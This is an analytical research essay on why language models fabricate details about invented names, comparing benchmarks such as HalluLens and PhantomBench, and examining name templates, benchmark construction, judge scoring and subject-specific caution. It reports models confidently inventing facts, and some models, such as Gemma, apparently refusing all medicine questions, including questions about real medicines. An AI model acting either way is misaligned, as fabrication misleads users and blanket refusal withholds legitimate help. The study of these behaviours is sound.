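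HalluLens gives a reason to doubt that name templates determine the order of categories. Its invented animals, plants and bacteria all have two-word Latin names, but models described the bacteria much more often than the animals, so something other than the form of the name must explain that difference.

### What the question asks for

PhantomBench is better suited to testing answer templates, because Jung and Gonen asked several questions about the same names. Existence questions need only a yes or no, so a template for writing descriptions wouldn't help answer them. Questions about meaning, date and place require a particular detail. The average rates were 16% for existence, 22% for date, 29% for place and 33% for meaning.

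The table gives averages across the same six models, in percent, for seven of the categories.

| Category | Existence | Meaning | Date | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diseases | 22 | 47 | 21 | 28 |
| Festivals | 19 | 42 | 28 | 40 |
| Legal terms | 21 | 41 | 23 | 30 |
| Historical events | 17 | 33 | 28 | 34 |
| Creative works and places | 18 | 29 | 24 | 35 |
| Elections | 9 | 25 | 14 | 22 |
| One-word medical names | 10 | 22 | 18 | 20 |

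The order of the categories depends on the type of question. Invented diseases have the highest rate of all 17 categories for questions about meaning, but ten categories have a higher rate for questions about dates. Historical events are in the middle for meaning and second to festivals for dates.

Legal terms and historical events show this most clearly. On questions about meaning, Llama 3.1 8B fabricated answers for 34.5% of the invented legal terms and 10.0% of the invented historical events. On questions about date, the order reversed, with fabricated answers for 1.8% of the legal terms and 4.6% of the events. The same reversal occurs in Qwen 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and, by a negligible margin, Qwen 2.5 7B. The exceptions are Mistral 7B, which fabricated more often about legal terms on both questions, and Gemma 3 12B, which fabricated more often about historical events on both.

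This pattern would be expected if models follow answer templates, because people usually explain a legal term by defining it and rarely ask when it began, while an account of a battle nearly always includes a date. The scoring probably exaggerates the reversal, though, because it counts a reply that something has no particular date as abstention, and that reply is much more natural for a legal term than for a battle.

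Answer templates interfere less with the existence questions, so these questions show the effect of the names more clearly. Diseases had about twice the rate of one-word medical names on these questions (22% against 10%), and the ratio was nearly the same on the meaning questions. The gap was therefore present before the models had to describe anything, which suggests that the names caused it. The familiar whole words in the disease names seem a likelier cause than word endings, because one-word names such as "Convulorrhea" have recognisable medical endings too.

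Elections are a problem for this explanation. Their names and descriptions are both highly standardised, since nearly every account gives a date, a place and a result, but they have one of the two lowest rates in every column of the table. One possible reason is that the parts of the invented names don't fit together, which a strict pattern can make easier to detect. For example, Jung and Gonen's "Polish Amarante municipal election" has the right form, but Amarante is a town in Portugal.

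### Do loosely constrained questions invite invention?

Jung and Gonen explain the effect of the question differently. They suggest that models fabricate more when a question allows a wide range of plausible answers. For example, a question about meaning can be answered with almost anything, while a question about a date needs a particular date. To test this, they asked more questions about the technical terms in their smaller selection, including where the name came from, what the thing is used for and how it relates to other concepts. Models fabricated more on these open questions than on questions about date and place, as the explanation predicts.

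These questions differ in other ways too. "What is the fundamental difference between X and its predecessor?" presupposes that X exists and had a predecessor. "What is the Greek or Latin root of the term X?" can have a truthful answer even if nobody has ever used the term, because the word may contain a real root. The higher rates could come from stronger presuppositions or reasonable answers about the word itself, as well as from the range of possible answers.

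Comparing questions about where something is with questions about what it means is more informative, because a place is a narrower answer. Jung and Gonen's smaller selection allows this comparison for ten models, one of them at two levels of reasoning, which gives 11 results. For technical terms, questions about meaning had the higher fabrication rate in nine of the 11, as Jung and Gonen would expect. For events, works and places, questions about where they were had the higher rate in seven. Gemini 2.5 Pro fabricated 36% of its answers about where these things were and 29% of its answers about what they were. For GPT-OSS 20B at its low reasoning setting, the rates were 80% and 62%.

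This seems to depend on whether the detail belongs in a normal description of the thing. Events happen somewhere, but a scientific term doesn't usually have a location. The range of possible answers can't explain the result, because a question about place is equally narrow for both groups. Many event names also contain a place, so a model can answer a question about where the "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival" takes place by repeating part of the name.

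Presupposition doesn't explain everything either. Llama 3.1 8B invented dates less often than it affirmed existence in all 17 categories, not just technical terms. It could affirm an invented name with a single word, while a date required a specific claim. DeepSeek-R1 32B, like GPT-OSS 20B, shows the opposite pattern. It affirmed 9% of the invented terms but fabricated a meaning in 67% of its answers.

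### Is it wrong to infer a class from a suffix?

A pharmacist who had never heard of dimicillin would probably guess that it was a penicillin. Drug suffixes exist to make such guesses possible, and a model that associates "-cillin" with penicillins has learned something true. That association would help a user who had misspelled a real name or asked about a drug released after the model's training. On this view, part of what Mo and colleagues measured is sensible inference.

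The objection is strongest for their multiple-choice task. None of the options let a model answer that the drug was unfamiliar but its name suggested a penicillin. Choosing the definition of a penicillin is a fair response to such poor options, particularly since an unfamiliar drug may still exist.

The objection is weaker for open-ended answers, because a model can say that it is guessing. Mo and colleagues checked the open-ended answers that accepted invented drugs with real suffixes as real. They looked for any sign of uncertainty, including words such as "may" and explicit inferences from the suffix, and found one in 1.8% of these answers from Gemini 3 Flash and 27.1% from OLMo 3 7B Instruct. Among answers that accepted real drugs, the figures were 5.0% and 28.3%. The models hedged no more about invented drugs than about real ones, so a user couldn't have told them apart by the wording.

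Models also seldom mentioned the suffix when explaining a multiple-choice answer. Mo and colleagues gave each model 70 invented drugs with real suffixes. Qwen chose the matching definition for 41 of them and cited the suffix in 8 of those explanations. OLMo cited it in 12 of 26, so the claim that models rarely reveal their reasoning is too strong for OLMo. But for affix-dependent real drugs, both models almost never mentioned the suffix, although the tests indicate that they relied on it.

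A suffix also justifies only part of what the models wrote. It can support the claim that dimicillin would be an antibiotic, but not details of clinical trials or a brand name. Jung and Gonen count a guess from the parts of a name as abstention if it is openly labelled as a guess, so the objection mostly doesn't apply to the fabrication rates in PhantomBench, as long as the judge applied that rule consistently.

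### Can templates and density be told apart?

How well a model learns a naming pattern depends partly on how much training text covers the category. A model can learn that "-cillin" indicates a penicillin only from text about penicillins, and a category with many familiar names gives it more chances to learn the pattern. If models invented details about made-up drugs more often than about made-up festivals, the cause could be either the amount of text or the regularity of the names.

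The comparison between dimicillin and dimiglimto partly solves this problem. Both names belong to the same category and have the same invented stem, so the total amount of text about medicine can't explain why models accept one more often than the other. The difference could still arise because models have read a lot about drugs with names similar to dimicillin, such as ampicillin and amoxicillin.

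OLMo's training data are public, so Mo and colleagues could count how often each real drug appeared in them. Some drugs appeared more than a million times, and 37 didn't appear at all. The holistic score tended to be higher for more common drugs, with rank correlations of 0.17 in the multiple-choice task and 0.19 in the open-ended one. The affix score tended to be lower for more common drugs in the multiple-choice task, with a correlation of −0.21, but had no clear relationship with frequency in the open-ended task. These correlations are weak, but they suggest that text about an individual drug makes a model rely less on the suffix. Text about other drugs with the same suffix presumably has the opposite effect, because the model learns from it what the suffix means.

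The researchers also followed 100 drugs through OLMo's training. The model learned to associate suffixes with drug classes before it learned comparable facts about drugs that it recognises only by their full names. So a model may need less text to learn a category's pattern than to learn its members. This could matter for bacteria. Their names follow a strict pattern, but there are thousands of species, and some of the real ones that Münch and colleagues looked up had only four or five search results. A model could easily learn what a bacterium's name looks like and what a description of one contains without learning which bacteria exist.

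Medicines fit this explanation less well. They have some of the most regular names and descriptions of any category, but most models in HalluLens fabricated less about them than about living things. Most of those invented medicines imitate product names such as "Trixide-H Tablet", which don't necessarily contain a standard suffix, so the name template may have been weak. The answer template was still available, because the models were told that the thing was a medicine. If predictable descriptions do encourage fabrication, something else must have reduced it for medicines.

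## Explanation three: how the probes were made and scored

Some of the gap between medicines and bacteria may come from how the tests were made and scored, not from what models have learned about either. Researchers have to make up names, check that nothing real already has them, and decide which answers count as fabrication, and they often do this differently for different categories. A *construction artifact* is a difference in fabrication rates caused by these choices instead of by the category itself. Question wording can cause one, and can even reverse which of two categories has the higher rate. The choice of names and the scoring can have effects just as large.

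### Names made in different ways

Bang and colleagues recombined real names for some categories and had language models brainstorm names for the others. They made no category both ways, so category and method always change together. Suppose that a model's fabrication rate for category $k$ is

$$r_k = \mu + c_k + m_{j(k)}$$

where $\mu$ is an overall average, $c_k$ is the effect of the category, and $m_{j(k)}$ is the effect of the method that produced its names. If you add ten points to the effect of recombination and subtract ten from the effect of every category with recombined names, the formula gives exactly the same rates as before. GPT-4o's rate was 47 points higher for the recombined names than for the brainstormed ones. The category could account for all 47 of those points or none of them, and the data would look the same.

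There is some evidence that the method matters. Bang and colleagues found that the rate for brainstormed names depended on which model had suggested them. Mistral Nemo had its lowest rate, about 75%, on names it had suggested itself. Names from Llama 3.1 405B were harder for both GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B itself. The researchers therefore rotated three models, with two suggesting names and the third combining the suggestions. When they replaced GPT-4o with Claude 3 Sonnet, the three models they compared stayed in the same order. This is reassuring for ranking models, but comparing businesses with bacteria depends on the level of each rate, which could still change depending on which models suggest the names.

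Comparing only the recombined categories avoids this problem, but recombining words can preserve different information in different categories. Swapping words between species names usually leaves a real genus in place. For example, "Psychomyiella retortus" begins with a real genus of caddisflies, small insects with aquatic larvae. Bang and colleagues print an answer in which the model calls it a caddisfly and describes caddisfly larvae, which is roughly true of the genus. Medicine names such as "Dalevo-M Granules" and "Kiwiflam Berry Transpules" keep a piece of a brand name and a dosage form, and "Granules" doesn't indicate what the medicine treats. An invented species name therefore gives a model more true information to use, which could explain some of the gap between species and medicines.

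Even a single source can produce different kinds of name for different categories. The fantasy name generator that Liu and colleagues used gave them "Iron Soy Jelly" for a food, "Sruseoc" for an animal and "Eprurg" for a country. The food name is made of familiar words that suggest ingredients, while "Eprurg" has no recognisable parts. If a model described the foods more often than the countries, it could simply be because the food names gave it clues about what to describe.

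### Whole words and coined words

The largest gap in PhantomBench on questions about meaning is between invented diseases such as "hemophilia lymphoma" (47%) and medical names, mostly single words, such as "Clutterine" (22%).

Jung and Gonen made both groups with the same procedure. They took a real term and replaced half of its words with words from a pool of real words and blends of two real words. For a two-word disease, the result can consist entirely of real words. For a one-word term, the procedure has to replace the whole term, and a real word would fail the check for existence, so only blends remain. The form of the invented name therefore depends on the length of the real names in the category.

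The two groups also come from different sources. The diseases come from a list of disease names, while the one-word names come from a set of word pairs that researchers rated for similarity. That set includes drugs such as Tylenol as well as conditions, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of a name's form from the effect of the kind of thing it would refer to.

A third medical group helps to separate the two. The collection's medical expressions, such as "levamisole dermatitis", are also phrases, and Jung and Gonen made them in the same way. Their average rate on meaning questions was 37%, ten points below the diseases and 15 points above the coined words. Since the diseases and the medical expressions are both phrases, the ten-point gap probably reflects the source lists, or details such as phrase length. The 15-point gap could come from the form of the name, though the medical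 expressions and the coined words also differ in content.

The legal terms would allow a cleaner test, because the same list includes both phrases, such as "reversion nullius", and single coined words, such as "affirmoxy". If models described the legal phrases about twice as often as the coined legal words, the form of the name would probably explain most of the medical gap too. Jung and Gonen don't report the two kinds separately.

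### Vague names

A name can also be so vague that it's unclear what it would refer to. "Penapis lusitanica" could only be one particular species, but the "Delta Air train crash" could be a collision between a train and an aircraft, an accident on an airport shuttle, or a derailment that disrupted Delta's flights. The three models whose answers Jung and Gonen print each connected the name with a different supposed incident. Mistral 7B first said that the crash was not widely known, then suggested that the user might mean an incident involving Delta and a train.

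This is a reasonable way to treat a vague question, and sometimes it will lead to something real. One of the invented historical events is the "Battle for Wagner". Union troops attacked Fort Wagner in South Carolina twice in July 1863, and someone asking about the Battle for Wagner would probably mean one of those attacks. Describing them would be useful, but the scoring could easily count that answer as fabrication.

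Jung and Gonen had two fluent English speakers rate a sample of the names from 1 to 5 for specificity and plausibility. The table shows the average ratings. "Events and similar" means the invented events, works and places.

| Names | Specificity, invented | Specificity, rare real | Plausibility, invented | Plausibility, rare real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical terms | 3.06 | 3.25 | 3.89 | 3.50 |
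| Events and similar | 2.64 | 3.62 | 3.71 | 4.29 |

Only the difference in specificity for events and similar names was statistically significant (p = 0.02). This is modest evidence, because it was one of four such comparisons and used only 12 rare real names. The two raters agreed reasonably well on the specificity of these names, but their agreement on the plausibility of technical terms was barely better than chance.

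The low specificity ratings fit the way Jung and Gonen made the names. They combined a frequent pattern, such as "Battle for", with a rarer word or phrase from the same category. When the pattern didn't begin or end with a preposition or article that showed where the new part belonged, they added the new part to either side at random. This produced names such as "Bundesvision Song Contest Twin Peaks", from which it's hard to tell what the event would have been.

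Vagueness could raise or lower the fabrication rate. A vague name gives a model more real things to connect it with, but it also gives the model a good reason to ask the user for context, which counts as abstention. On meaning questions, the average rate was 37% for the technical terms and 32% for the vaguer events, works and places, so any increase from vagueness was too small to put the second group ahead. The ratings cover only these two broad groups. Explaining the differences between single categories would require knowing, for example, whether festivals have vaguer names than elections, which nobody has shown.

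### Names that turn out to be real

A test depends on the invented things not existing, which is much harder to check for some categories than for others. Under the international code for naming bacteria, a new name becomes valid only when one particular journal publishes or lists it, so a tester can check an invented bacterium against a nearly complete list. Bookshops have no such list. A small shop may have no website, or one that search engines hardly cover, and a new shop can open the week after the check. A name can also belong to something else that is real. Storyhouse is an arts centre and library in Chester, England, so a tester who uses the name for an invented bookshop in Hong Kong has to rule out a real bookshop of that name there.

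Another problem with local events is that people refer to them in many different ways. Jung and Gonen treated a name as invented if it had no exact match, in any of four styles of capitalisation, in a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words). One name that passed was "Ava Tropical depression". A tropical cyclone named Ava struck Madagascar in January 2018, but an exact search for "Ava Tropical depression" wouldn't find an article that calls it "Cyclone Ava". The collection also ends in 2023, so searching it can't show whether a name has been used since.

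Official-looking lists can have gaps too. Bang and colleagues checked their species against about 145,000 taxonomic records, but biologists have described roughly two million species, so some of the invented animals could be real insects that the database lacks. One worked example in their scoring instructions for non-existent medicines is an answer that describes "Acivir Cream" as an antiviral for herpes infections. Acivir is a real Indian brand of aciclovir, which does treat herpes. If the name was one of the recombined ones, a correct answer counted as a fabrication.

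Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel (2024), in *HypoTermQA*, measured how often invented terms already appear on the web. They asked GPT-3.5 to invent 50 terms made of common words for each of 20 popular topics, then searched for each exact phrase. Of the 1,000 terms, 210 already appeared, with the number per topic ranging from 0 to 26. They acknowledge that a phrase can appear on the web without being the name of anything, and that a real thing can be missing from the web. Still, a tester who skipped the search could have ended up with almost no real terms for one topic and about half for another.

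The effect on a measured rate is easy to calculate. If a share $s$ of the supposedly invented names are real, and the model describes a share $q$ of those real things, then

$$r_{\text{measured}} = (1-s)\,r + s\,q$$

where $r$ is the fabrication rate for names that really are invented. Suppose the true rate is 20%, the model describes 80% of the real things, and 5% of the names are real. The measured rate is 0.95 × 20% + 0.05 × 80% = 23%, so the error is three percentage points. With 52% real names, as in the worst topic before the web search, it would be 51%.

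If 5% of the supposedly made-up names are real, they can raise the measured fabrication rate by at most five points, which is small compared with most of the gaps in HalluLens. The error matters much more for a model that rarely fabricates. If the model's true rate is 1%, those real names raise the measured rate to about 5%, and most of the apparent fabrications are answers about real things. Researchers who compare categories on the best current models will need much cleaner lists than the older tests did.

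The error is also smaller if the real things are very obscure, because models respond to rare real names much as they do to invented ones. For a little-known shop, $q$ may be close to $r$. The error is largest when a supposedly invented name is close to that of something well known, such as Fort Wagner.

### How a judge scores an uncertain answer

Researchers usually have another language model decide whether each answer is a fabrication, and a scoring rule that looks neutral can affect some categories more than others. One example is a rule for answers that explain a name by its parts. A model asked about "levamisole dermatitis" might reply that the name suggests a skin inflammation caused by levamisole. This is a good guess, because levamisole is a real drug that can cause skin reactions. A model can't do the same for "Clutterine" or for a bookshop called Storyhouse, because the parts of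 those names reveal too little.

Jung and Gonen had the judging model score answers with two sets of instructions. The more detailed set sorts abstentions into types, one of which is guessing from the parts of a name. But the fabrication rates come from a simpler set, under which the judge decides yes or no whether an answer expresses enough uncertainty. That set doesn't mention guesses from the parts of a name, so the judge could have counted some of these guesses as fabrications, which would have raised the rates for diseases and other phrases more than those for coined words.

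If so, the effect should be largest for questions about meaning, because the parts of a name can suggest what it means but rarely when it appeared. The gap between diseases and coined words follows that pattern, at 25 points for meaning, 12 for existence, 7 for place and less than 3 for date. The date gap is so small mainly because of Gemma 3 12B, which gave dates for 74% of the coined words and only 58% of the diseases. Answer templates would also produce a larger gap for meaning, so the pattern doesn't prove that the judge was at fault. Guesses from parts should matter less for existence questions, but the gap there is still 12 points, so the scoring rule and answer templates together could explain up to about half of the gap for meaning.

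Hedged answers are another problem. Bang and colleagues gave their judge different sets of worked examples for species and medicines. An answer that "Psychomyiella retortus" *appears to be* a species of caddisfly counts as accepting the name, but an answer that "Dalevo-M Granules" *seems to be* a specific medication doesn't. The different labels are defensible because the second answer also includes a warning that the name isn't widely recognised. But a judge given these examples might treat "seems to be" as a sign of doubt for medicines and ignore it for species, which would lower the measured rate for medicines. The medicine set also has a strict example, the vague reply about Trixide-H Tablet, so the overall effect could be to raise or lower that rate.

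Checks against human scoring don't settle this. The judge in HalluLens agreed with people on 94.8% of 440 answers, but that figure pools the categories. Jung and Gonen checked 120 answers, about seven for each of their 17 categories. A judge could be unreliable on one category without changing the overall agreement much, but it would have to be very unreliable to produce a 40-point gap.

Simpler scoring can also misclassify answers. Liu and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it contained words that indicate abstention, apology or denial. One of their medicine questions is about what to do after an overdose, and the right advice is to call the emergency services, whether or not the medicine exists. An answer that gave only this advice might contain none of those words and would count as a failure to refuse. None of their questions about animals or countries has a safe answer of this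 kind, so the rule could make models seem to invent details about medicines more often than they do. The rule could also count an answer as a refusal if it apologised for not being able to give medical advice and then described the medicine anyway.

The rules also differ on answers that ignore the invented name. A third of the questions in HypoTermQA combine an invented term with a real one, and an answer that leaves out the invented term counts as an error. GPT-3.5 left it out in 5% of its answers to these questions and Llama 2 70B in 8%. In Omar and colleagues' medical test, a model failed only if it elaborated on the invented detail, so an answer that discussed the patient's real symptoms and ignored the invented one would have passed. The same behaviour would therefore produce a lower failure rate in the medical test.

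### Differences that construction doesn't explain

The comparisons in the table are not equally vulnerable to these problems. The averages for HalluLens again leave out the two Gemma models.

| Comparison | What differs apart from the category | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Bacteria and animals, HalluLens | Possibly gaps in the database | 25 points |
| Bacteria and medicines, HalluLens | What recombination preserves, the list for checking names, the examples for the judge | 41 points |
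| Medicines and businesses, events and products, HalluLens | How the names were made, how the researchers checked them, a city or country in many of the questions | 10 points |
| Diseases and one-word medical names, PhantomBench | Form of the name, source list, the chance to guess from the parts | 25 points |

The gap between bacteria and animals is the hardest to dismiss as an effect of how the probes were made and scored. Bang and colleagues made both sets of names by recombining two-part Latin names from one database, put them into the same ten question forms, and scored the answers with the same examples. All 13 models described the bacteria more often, by between 1 point (Llama 3.1 405B) and 61 points (Qwen 2.5 14B). Invented names that happen to be real can't plausibly account for this. Even if a model described every real bacterium, about half of the 2,000 invented ones would have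 to be real to raise the average from 50% to 76%. Gaps in the database would probably raise the rate for animals more, because there are far more named animals than named bacteria for it to miss.

That doesn't prove models are worse at recognising invented bacteria. The tests didn't include matched real names, so models may describe any bacterium, real or invented, more readily than any animal. But the cause has to be something about bacteria and animals, or about how models treat them, since the tests were so similar.

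The low rates for medicines are harder to interpret because both the names and the scoring differ from those for species. Mistral Nemo described 96% of the invented medicines and 74% of the invented animals, while Claude 3 Sonnet described 11% of the medicines and 62% of the animals. If the medicine names were simply easier to recognise as false, both models should have described fewer medicines than animals. Both saw names made in the same way, and the same judge scored their answers. The names and scoring could have widened or narrowed the difference for each model, but they can't explain why the differences go in opposite directions unless the models also responded differently to medicines.

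The same reasoning applies to festivals and diseases in PhantomBench. Llama 3.1 8B described far more of the diseases, and Mistral 7B described more of the festivals, although both models received the same names and the same judge scored them. A crossed design, which would use every method of making names for every category, would show how much the form of the names contributes to such reversals.

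## Explanation four: caution that differs by subject

Claude 3 Sonnet described far fewer invented medicines than invented animals, and Mistral Nemo did the reverse with the same names, possibly because a developer can train a model to be more careful about medicines than about animals without teaching it anything new about which medicines exist.

Post-training usually begins with example answers for the model to imitate. Developers then reward the model for answers that people prefer, or that a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems. If many of the examples decline to give medical or legal advice, the model may learn to decline whenever a question looks medical or legal. Helpful, detailed examples about wildlife or history would make it more likely to answer questions on those subjects. This kind of training changes $g$, the share of unfamiliar names that a model describes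 anyway, and could change it by a different amount in each subject. It needn't affect $f$, the share of invented names that the model wrongly treats as familiar.

### Why guessing pays

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models keep inventing things after post-training partly because developers optimise them for tests like these. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but "I don't know" could still score lower on its scale than a fair answer that contained an invention.

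They propose that each question should state a confidence threshold $t$ and that a wrong answer should cost $t/(1-t)$ points. If a model's chance of being right is $p$, the expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. A wrong answer costs one point at a threshold of 50% and nine points at 90%. A model that is 60% sure would gain 0.2 points on average by answering at the first threshold and lose 3 at the second. For an unfamiliar name, $p$ has to include the chance that the thing doesn't exist.

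This argument is about the best strategy on a test, so it doesn't establish how any particular developer trained a model. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the related point that a model shifts towards detailed fabrications if its training rewards favour long, confident answers over accurate ones.

Both arguments could explain why models invent details in general, but not why they do so less often about medicines than about bacteria. If errors carry no penalty, the threshold for answering is zero in every subject. For models to be more cautious in some subjects, the threshold would have to vary, for example because the people who rate a model's answers penalize medical errors more severely. Kalai and colleagues note that the ideal penalty might reflect the likely harm, but they consider this impractical because the harm depends on the application and its users.

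### Refusing everything or raising the bar

A model that is cautious about medicines could refuse questions about them whatever the name, or it could answer only when it is more confident than it needs to be for animals. Both lower the fabrication rate, but only the second uses the model's ability to recognise names.

Suppose a model describes 80% of invented medicines and 95% of real ones, and its developer then trains it to refuse three quarters of all questions about medicines. It now describes 20% of the invented medicines and 24% of the real ones. The fabrication rate has fallen by 60 percentage points, and only the figure for real medicines shows that the model is no better at telling invented medicines from real ones.

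The Gemma 2 models are the extreme case, apparently refusing 100% of questions about made-up medicines. Bang and colleagues say that Gemma also refuses questions about real medicines, but they give no figures for this.

The other models in HalluLens also differ in how much lower their rates are for medicines. The table compares each model's average rate for invented animals, plants and bacteria with its rate for invented medicines, in percent. The gaps, in percentage points, come from the unrounded rates.

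| Developer | Models | Animals, plants and bacteria | Medicines | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemma 2 9B, 27B | 78, 81 | 0, 0 | 78, 81 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku, Sonnet | 83, 77 | 28, 11 | 55, 66 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 81 | 22 | 59 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 2.5 7B, 14B | 73, 57 | 38, 21 | 36, 36 |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 8B, 70B, 405B, Llama 3.3 70B | 25, 48, 12, 75 | 4, 19, 9, 42 | 21, 30, 3, 33 |
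| Mistral | Mistral 7B, Nemo | 96, 89 | 90, 96 | 6, −6 |

Models from the same developer mostly have similar gaps, as we'd expect if the gap depends on each developer's post-training choices. This isn't proof, because a developer's models may also share training data. Also, Llama 3.1 405B invents details so rarely, and the Mistral models so often, that their gaps could only be small.

Blanket refusal seems unlikely to explain GPT-4o's lower rate for medicines. If it would otherwise have invented details about medicines as often as it did about living things (81%), it would have to refuse about 73% of all questions about medicines, including real medicines. That would be surprising, since it declined only 4% of the Wikipedia questions. Greater caution about unfamiliar medicines is more plausible, although the names and the scoring could also explain part of the gap.

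General willingness to answer still matters for medicines. Bang and colleagues found no significant agreement between models' rankings on medicines and on living things, and suspected that Gemma's refusals were responsible. Their figures support this. Kendall's rank correlation between the rates for medicines and animals is about 0.25 across all 13 models, but 0.64 without the two Gemma models. Among the other 11 models, those that describe more invented animals also tend to describe more invented medicines.

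### The same subject, asked about differently

Even Gemma isn't cautious about all medical subjects. On Jung and Gonen's questions about meaning, both Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B invented details most often for made-up diseases and legal terms, two areas where developers have good reason to want caution.

This may be because asking what a term means is more like using a dictionary than asking for advice. HalluLens asked for information about a medicine, which is closer to the requests that refusal training would target. But Gemma 2 9B described 17% of the one-word medical names in PhantomBench, some of which sound like drugs, so it didn't refuse every question that might be about a drug.

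Other medical tests are also evidence against a general caution about medicine. The models that Omar and colleagues tested usually elaborated on the invented details in descriptions of patients. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions without definite answers, drawn from 20 question sets. The models almost never abstained on MediQ, one of the medical sets, whose questions leave out information about the patient, but they abstained almost perfectly on a small set about things nobody knows. A medical exam question may not trigger the caution that a question about taking a medicine would.

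The form of the request also affects how often models decline questions about real things. Claude 3 Haiku declined 64% of Bang and colleagues' short Wikipedia questions, which asked for one precise fact, but 9% of the prompts that asked for a paragraph or more. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the figures were 57% and 7%. The prompts for longer answers avoided the most obscure pages, so part of the difference comes from easier topics. But a model asked to describe something can also keep its answer short and vague instead of declining, which it can't do when asked for a precise date.

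Caution that differs by subject may explain why the Claude 3 models declined more than half of the short questions about real things but accepted over 90% of the invented bacteria. The questions about bacteria asked for a description, which left room for a short, hedged answer. Bang and colleagues suggest that how a model refuses may depend on its instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches it to follow requests. If Claude expressed caution by abstaining on medicines and hedging on species, its gap of 55 to 66 points would partly reflect how it expressed doubt. Bang and colleagues didn't count the hedged answers, so the size of this effect is unknown.

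### Training a model to reason

Post-training can also make a model less cautious. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two models trained to reason step by step with the ordinary versions they were based on. Abstention was 24% lower on average in the reasoning models, and it was lower in every set of questions, including maths and science, which such training concentrates on. Training a model on one subject can therefore change its willingness to answer in another.

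They also followed a series of models called Tülu 3 through the stages of post-training. Imitating example answers and then learning from people's preferences mostly increased abstention, but the first of these stages sharply reduced it on questions with missing information. The researchers suggest that the example answers may have included too few such questions. The final stage, which rewarded the models for solving maths problems and following instructions when a program could check the result, reduced abstention on the other kinds of question.

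The same mechanism could produce differences between categories of invented entity. If the examples include plenty of unknown medicines and no unknown festivals, a model could learn to abstain from answering questions about the medicines but not the festivals. Most AbstentionBench questions involve other problems, such as false premises and missing details, so they don't test this directly.

A model can abstain less often without becoming worse at detecting a problem. Reasoning models often expressed uncertainty in their written reasoning but then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly finds that reasoning models internally detect that a problem has no solution but fail to abstain. Recognition and the tendency to answer can therefore change separately, as this explanation requires.

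Jung and Gonen's results are consistent with reasoning models being less cautious in every subject. DeepSeek-R1 32B fabricated a meaning for about two thirds of the invented names in both broad groups. But when they raised GPT-OSS 20B from low to medium reasoning, its fabrication rate on questions about meaning fell from 55% to 41% for terms and from 62% to 58% for the other names. At the medium setting, though, it failed to finish about 20% of its answers about terms and 40% of those about the other names. The rates exclude these unfinished answers, so the improvement could partly reflect which answers it finished.

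### Specialised models

Specialised training can add knowledge as well as change how cautious a model is. The difference in fabrication rate between a specialised model and its general version therefore doesn't measure caution alone, even though the two models have much in common.

MedGemma's fabrication rate in Jung and Gonen's test, 47% against 90% for its general version, fits two opposite accounts:

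- **Only caution changed.** If both versions treated 10% of the invented terms as familiar, the share of the remaining terms that the model described anyway fell from 89% to 41%.
- **Only recognition changed.** In this case $g$ stayed the same. It can't have been above 47%, because a model that never mistook an invented term for a familiar one would still have a fabrication rate of $g$. To reach 90%, the general version must have treated at least 81% of the invented terms as familiar.

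The second account requires very poor recognition, but the results don't rule it out. The general version averaged 90% over the four types of question, so it must have said that at least 60% of the terms existed when asked, even if it fabricated every answer to the other three types.

A loss of caution could plausibly explain why rates rose for BioMistral and the legal model SaulLM. Extra medical or legal text could interfere with what a model learned in post-training, as Nutter and colleagues' made-up documents seem to have done. The amount of training may matter too. Kalai and colleagues cite a study by Gekhman and colleagues in which training a model on new information first reduced hallucination and later increased it. BioMistral might even have become better at recognising medical terms but lost so much caution that its rate still rose.

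Testing real names too would help to separate these effects. Mo and colleagues did this. In their open-ended task, Meditron3-7B could not reliably distinguish 474 of 653 real drugs from nonsense words, compared with 258 for the general model it was based on.

Jung and Gonen tested only general models on common real names. Most of these models abstained much more on invented names than on common ones, so indiscriminate refusal doesn't fully explain their low fabrication rates. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B abstained the most on common names. The common names include 584 from medicine and 400 from science, enough to check whether a model abstains more on medicine, but the published figures combine them.

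### Gaps that caution could explain

Caution is a plausible explanation for the low rates of invented details about medicines in HalluLens. It accounts for Gemma's zeros and could account for much of the gap in GPT-4o and the Claude 3 models. It could also explain why Mistral Nemo doesn't have the same gap, if its developer did less to make it careful about medicines.

Caution that differs by subject explains the PhantomBench results much less well. Caution about medicine should lower the rate for diseases, but diseases have the highest average. Llama 3.1 8B described invented diseases far more often than invented festivals, the opposite of what we would expect from a model with special caution about medicine. The low rate for one-word medical names would fit if models were careful about drugs but not about diseases, although the form of the names could also explain it.

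Caution also probably doesn't explain the gap between bacteria and animals. Developers have no obvious reason to make a model more careful about an unknown beetle than about an unknown bacterium. If anything, concern about dangerous pathogens should make models more reluctant to discuss bacteria, yet they invent details about made-up bacteria more often than about made-up animals.

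## An experiment that would separate the explanations

Each of the four explanations fits some of the measured gaps, but the published tests can't separate them because several other things change whenever the category does. In HalluLens, for example, the method of making the names changed too. A *crossed design* avoids this by combining every category with every method of making names, every form of name and every question. Mo and colleagues crossed real and invented stems with real and invented endings, but only for medicines.

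### The design

Nine categories would cover the main kinds of entity and the most disputed gaps: people, papers, medicines, diseases, companies, animals, bacteria, laws and festivals. Each category would get invented names in three forms:

- coined words with no recognisable part, such as "Ulmendria"
- familiar words in an unfamiliar combination, such as "Amber Field"
- a coined word or stem in the category's own name template, such as "dimicillin" or "Ulmendria Film Festival"

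Every category would share the same names in the first two forms. A model would be asked about "Ulmendria" as a medicine in one conversation, a company in another and a festival in a third. If it described the festival but not the medicine, the name couldn't be the reason. Names in a category's own template can't be shared with other categories, but researchers can make them the same way for each category, taking half from a program that recombines pieces of real names and half from a language model asked for suggestions.

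Each name would go into the same four questions: whether the thing exists, what it is, when it first appeared and where it comes from. Every question would state the category, so the model wouldn't have to guess it from the name.

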